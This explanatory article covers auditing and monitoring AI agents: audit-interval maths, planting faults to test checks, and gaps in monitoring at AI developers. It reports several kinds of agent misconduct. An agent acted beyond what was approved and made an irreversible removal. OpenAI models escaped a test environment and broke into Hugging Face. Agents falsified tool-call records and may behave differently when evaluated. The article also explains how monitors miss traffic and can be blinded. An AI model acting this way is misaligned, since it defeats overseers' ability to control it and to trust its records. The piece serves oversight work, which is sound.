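Whether an action can be undone can depend on the time of day. The manager can delete a duplicate order at 5.30 pm, but after 6 pm the workshop has to return the parts. Other actions are irreversible as soon as they are taken. ASD (2026) cites an ABC News report about an AI assistant that, without approval, changed a gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse the removal.

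Partnership on AI's three factors don't include likelihood, which ASD recommends considering alongside impact and reversibility. Suppose one outcome costs the workshop $50 every week, or $2,600 a year, and another costs $10,000 once in ten years, or an average of $1,000 a year. The manager may still deal with the second one first if the workshop could not recover from a sudden $10,000 loss.

These factors give too little weight to a stopped monitor. It does no damage by itself and is easy to restart, but while it is down, nobody receives the alarms that would reveal other failures. Operators should therefore make the heartbeat receiver one of the first outside checks they set up.

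### How often to audit

Some outside checks run on every order, while others run at intervals. A storekeeper who compares the supplier's shelf with its records once a week is doing an audit. A fault in those records can go unnoticed between audits.

Safety engineers have the same problem with equipment that rarely operates, such as emergency valves. Under IEC 61508, they distinguish faults that equipment detects by itself from faults that only a test or a real emergency reveals. Adapted to an agent, a simplified version of the standard's formula is:

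share of time in an undetected fault ≈ fault rate × (1 − share caught by self-checks) × interval / 2

The interval is divided by two because a fault is about equally likely to begin at any time between audits, so on average it lasts half the interval before the next audit finds it. Suppose a fault occurs once per 1,000 hours, or about once every six weeks. If self-checks catch none of these faults, weekly audits leave the system in an undetected fault for 0.001 × 168 / 2, or 8.4% of the time. With daily audits, the figure is 0.001 × 24 / 2, or 1.2%.

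The approximation is good only when the fault rate, the share that self-checks miss and the interval multiply to a small number. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, give the integral behind it. If x is that product, the exact share is:

1 − (1 − e^(−x)) / x

For weekly audits, x is 0.168 and the exact share is 7.9%. For audits every 30 days, x is 0.72 and the exact share is 29%, but the approximation gives 36%. The approximation overestimates the share, so it is conservative.

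Better self-checks have a limited effect if many faults are unobservable. Suppose half of all faults, such as outdated stock records, leave no trace in the system's evidence, so self-checks catch none of them. If self-checks catch 90% of the other half, they catch 45% of the total. With weekly audits, an undetected fault is then present 4.6% of the time. Perfect self-checks would reduce this only to 4.2%, while auditing twice as often would reduce it to 2.3%.

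An audit can also be incomplete. *Partial Proof Testing Example*, from the UK's Health and Safety Executive, considers a valve with 0.016 dangerous failures a year. With a full test every four years, the valve is in a failed state 3.2% of the time on average. Adding a partial test every three months reduces this to 1.5%, because the partial test finds the faults that cause 0.009 of the 0.016 yearly failures. Even an hourly partial test could not bring the figure below 1.4%, because only the full test finds the other faults. Similarly, counting one popular part every day does not reveal errors in the records of other parts.

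Repair time also counts if the agent keeps working during the repair. The full formula in the 61508 Association's guide adds it to half the interval. If the workshop audits daily but the supplier takes three days to correct its records, the share is 0.001 × (12 + 72), which is 8.4% again. Lundteigen and Rausand point out that repair time does not matter if the process is in a safe state during the repair. The workshop could achieve this by suspending orders for the affected part.

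HSE limits the formula to equipment that has to act at most once a year, such as an emergency valve, because the aim is to find the fault before an emergency occurs. But the purchasing agent places orders every day, so some will probably go wrong before the audit. If it places 1,000 orders at a steady rate, a share of 8.4% means it places about 84 of them during an undetected fault. The real number may be lower, because a missing delivery could reveal the fault before the next audit. A single harmful action, such as the cut to a colleague's order, is not a lasting fault, and it has to be caught by the 6 pm collection.

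The manager can estimate the fault rate from the audits themselves. If 50 weekly audits, covering 8,400 hours, find eight faults, the rate is about one per 1,000 hours. The first few months provide little data, so frequent audits make sense at first, with longer intervals if they find few faults.

Official guidance does not yet provide a standard interval. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes best practices and validated methods as still at an early stage. It lists how often to monitor as an open question and logging activity across distributed systems as a difficulty. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency requires government agencies to monitor individual agents continuously. Continuous monitoring shortens the delay in detecting observable failures but does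 not help detect unobservable ones.

### Planting faults to test the map

A map records what its authors believe about the system, and planting faults can show where they are wrong. For example, the manager plants an order for 400 filters in the test account, which the supplier never collects from. The map lists misread quantities as observable, but no alarm sounds because the limit is 500. The harness has the evidence and a check that reads it, so the fix is to lower the limit or compare the order with the mechanic's email.

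If the map correctly marks an outcome as unobservable, a planted failure should trigger the outside check but none of the internal ones. For example, the supplier could agree to list a dummy part with 50 units in stock and leave its shelf empty. If the person who answers the phone says that 50 units are available, they have read the database without looking at the shelf, so the call is not an outside check. If an internal check raises an alarm, the outcome may be observable after all, or the planted failure may have left a clue that a real one would not.

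The operator also needs to confirm that each planted fault took effect. In Kraishan's experiments, two kinds of fault could occur only if the agent called a particular tool, and they took effect in 71% and 74% of their trials. If an operator plants 100 faults, 71 take effect, and a check catches 60, the check has caught 85% of the faults that occurred, but dividing by 100 would give 60%. Before collecting data, Kraishan ran a self-test on every task to confirm that normal runs contained no fault and that each planted fault would occur exactly once.

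Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Agentic Executions Fail*, planted ten types of fault in five multi-agent applications and checked the faults by comparing each run with a fault-free run on the same input. They collected 250 faulty and 25 normal records. For most types, the comparison confirmed that the fault left a clear trace. A 15-second delay added to messages between agents was harder to see, because normal variation often hid it. The measured difference from the fault-free run ranged from 3 seconds faster to 26 seconds slower.

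That method cannot confirm an unobservable outcome, which leaves no trace to compare. Someone has to confirm the planted fault at its source, for example by looking at the dummy part's shelf.

A monitor may fail to recognise a fault even when the records contain a trace of it. Zhang and colleagues removed all labels and asked language models to identify the type of fault from a single record. The best model, DeepSeek-v4-pro, was right 24.8% of the time. Naming the exact fault is harder than noticing that something is wrong, so this figure is not a detection rate. The models almost never identified a bypassed guardrail, a check that should have blocked a forbidden request but let it through. The record contained a "pass", so a model had to judge the request against the policy to see the error. Giving the models the fault-free run did not solve this, although it improved results for some other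 faults.

The result depends strongly on which faults the operator plants. *AgentCheck* (2026) describes a tool that plants faults by altering the replies agents get from their tools. In tests of five agent configurations, agents passed about 92% of trials with tool-execution faults and 92% with security faults, but only 48% with data-quality faults. An operator who plants mostly timeouts and error messages will therefore get a result that looks too good. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) includes a separate test that replaces a correct value with a plausible wrong one. The paper also fixes the schedule of planted faults in advance, so that different methods are tested on the same ones. An operator can do the same to compare a check before and after a change.

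The workshop should plant at least one fault for every row of the map, and more for the outcomes that would do the most harm. If a check catches all 20 planted faults, it could still miss up to about 14% of faults of that kind, at 95% confidence. ASD also warns that agents may behave differently when they are being evaluated, so planted faults should resemble ordinary work.

### When one permission changes the map

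In ASD's fictional company, staff reviewed the procurement agent's permissions only when they first deployed it. Other agents later began to rely on its output, but nobody reconsidered its access.

A single new permission can invalidate a whole column. Suppose the workshop gives its agent a file-tidying tool that can write to the folder containing the log. The log holds the only lasting copy of the agent's requests and the database's replies. A cut to a colleague's order would therefore become unobservable, and so would an order that the agent reported but never placed, even though no check had changed. ASD recommends that agents have no write access to logs and that a person review any request to delete them.

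New tools also add rows. If the agent can now send emails, it can promise a customer a date or disclose the workshop's prices. Changes outside the workshop, such as a new version of the supplier's stock service or a different model behind the agent, also matter. After each change, the manager only needs to reconsider the affected channels, add any new outcomes and repeat the planted faults that depend on them.

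### Coverage at AI developers

Companies that develop AI use agents on a far larger scale, often with access to sensitive systems. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent evaluators work inside these companies with access similar to an employee's. Among other tasks, they would determine how much of the agents' activity the company's monitors cover.

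Charnock and colleagues describe three sources of gaps. A company may exempt some traffic from monitoring. Its sorting rules may send risky activity to a cheaper, weaker monitor. The records the monitor reads may also be incomplete.

The evaluator METR found gaps of the first kind at Anthropic in March 2026. The monitoring it examined did not cover traffic from outside Claude Code and missed calls by subagents, which handle parts of a task for another agent. Changing a single setting could also make the system misclassify an agent's traffic, which made monitoring much less likely. METR considered this flaw very hard to find without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. An outside review also reported gaps in one developer's monitoring coverage as of July 2026.

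In an account of how it monitors its internal coding agents, OpenAI reported that less than 0.1% of traffic goes unmonitored. That figure does not necessarily apply to the company's other AI activity. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI was not running its monitors of written reasoning on the cybersecurity evaluations involved. It later extended its monitoring requirements to evaluations and training in which sufficiently capable models use tools.

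A high average can hide such a gap. A company that monitors all but 0.1% of a million coding sessions and none of its 5,000 cybersecurity tests leaves only 0.6% of its sessions unmonitored (6,000 of 1,005,000). But that 0.6% includes every session in which its agents practise breaking into systems. Coverage figures are therefore more useful when a company gives them separately for each kind of activity and level of access. According to Charnock and colleagues, developers do not currently publish the share of their internal agent activity that they monitor.

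The Hugging Face incident also shows how records can be incomplete. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts because software environments had restarted or runs had ended early. In about 7% of the transcripts they reviewed, agents had used techniques that falsified the record of their tool calls. A monitor that read every transcript could still have missed or misjudged some of what the agents did.

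To measure coverage, Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators send test activity through the live monitoring system and check whether it arrives. Evaluators could also test whether an agent can get its own traffic exempted. These tests can find traffic missing from a company's own statistics, since a monitoring system cannot count sessions it never receives. The results may soon be out of date because companies keep changing their agents and monitors, so Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment over occasional visits.
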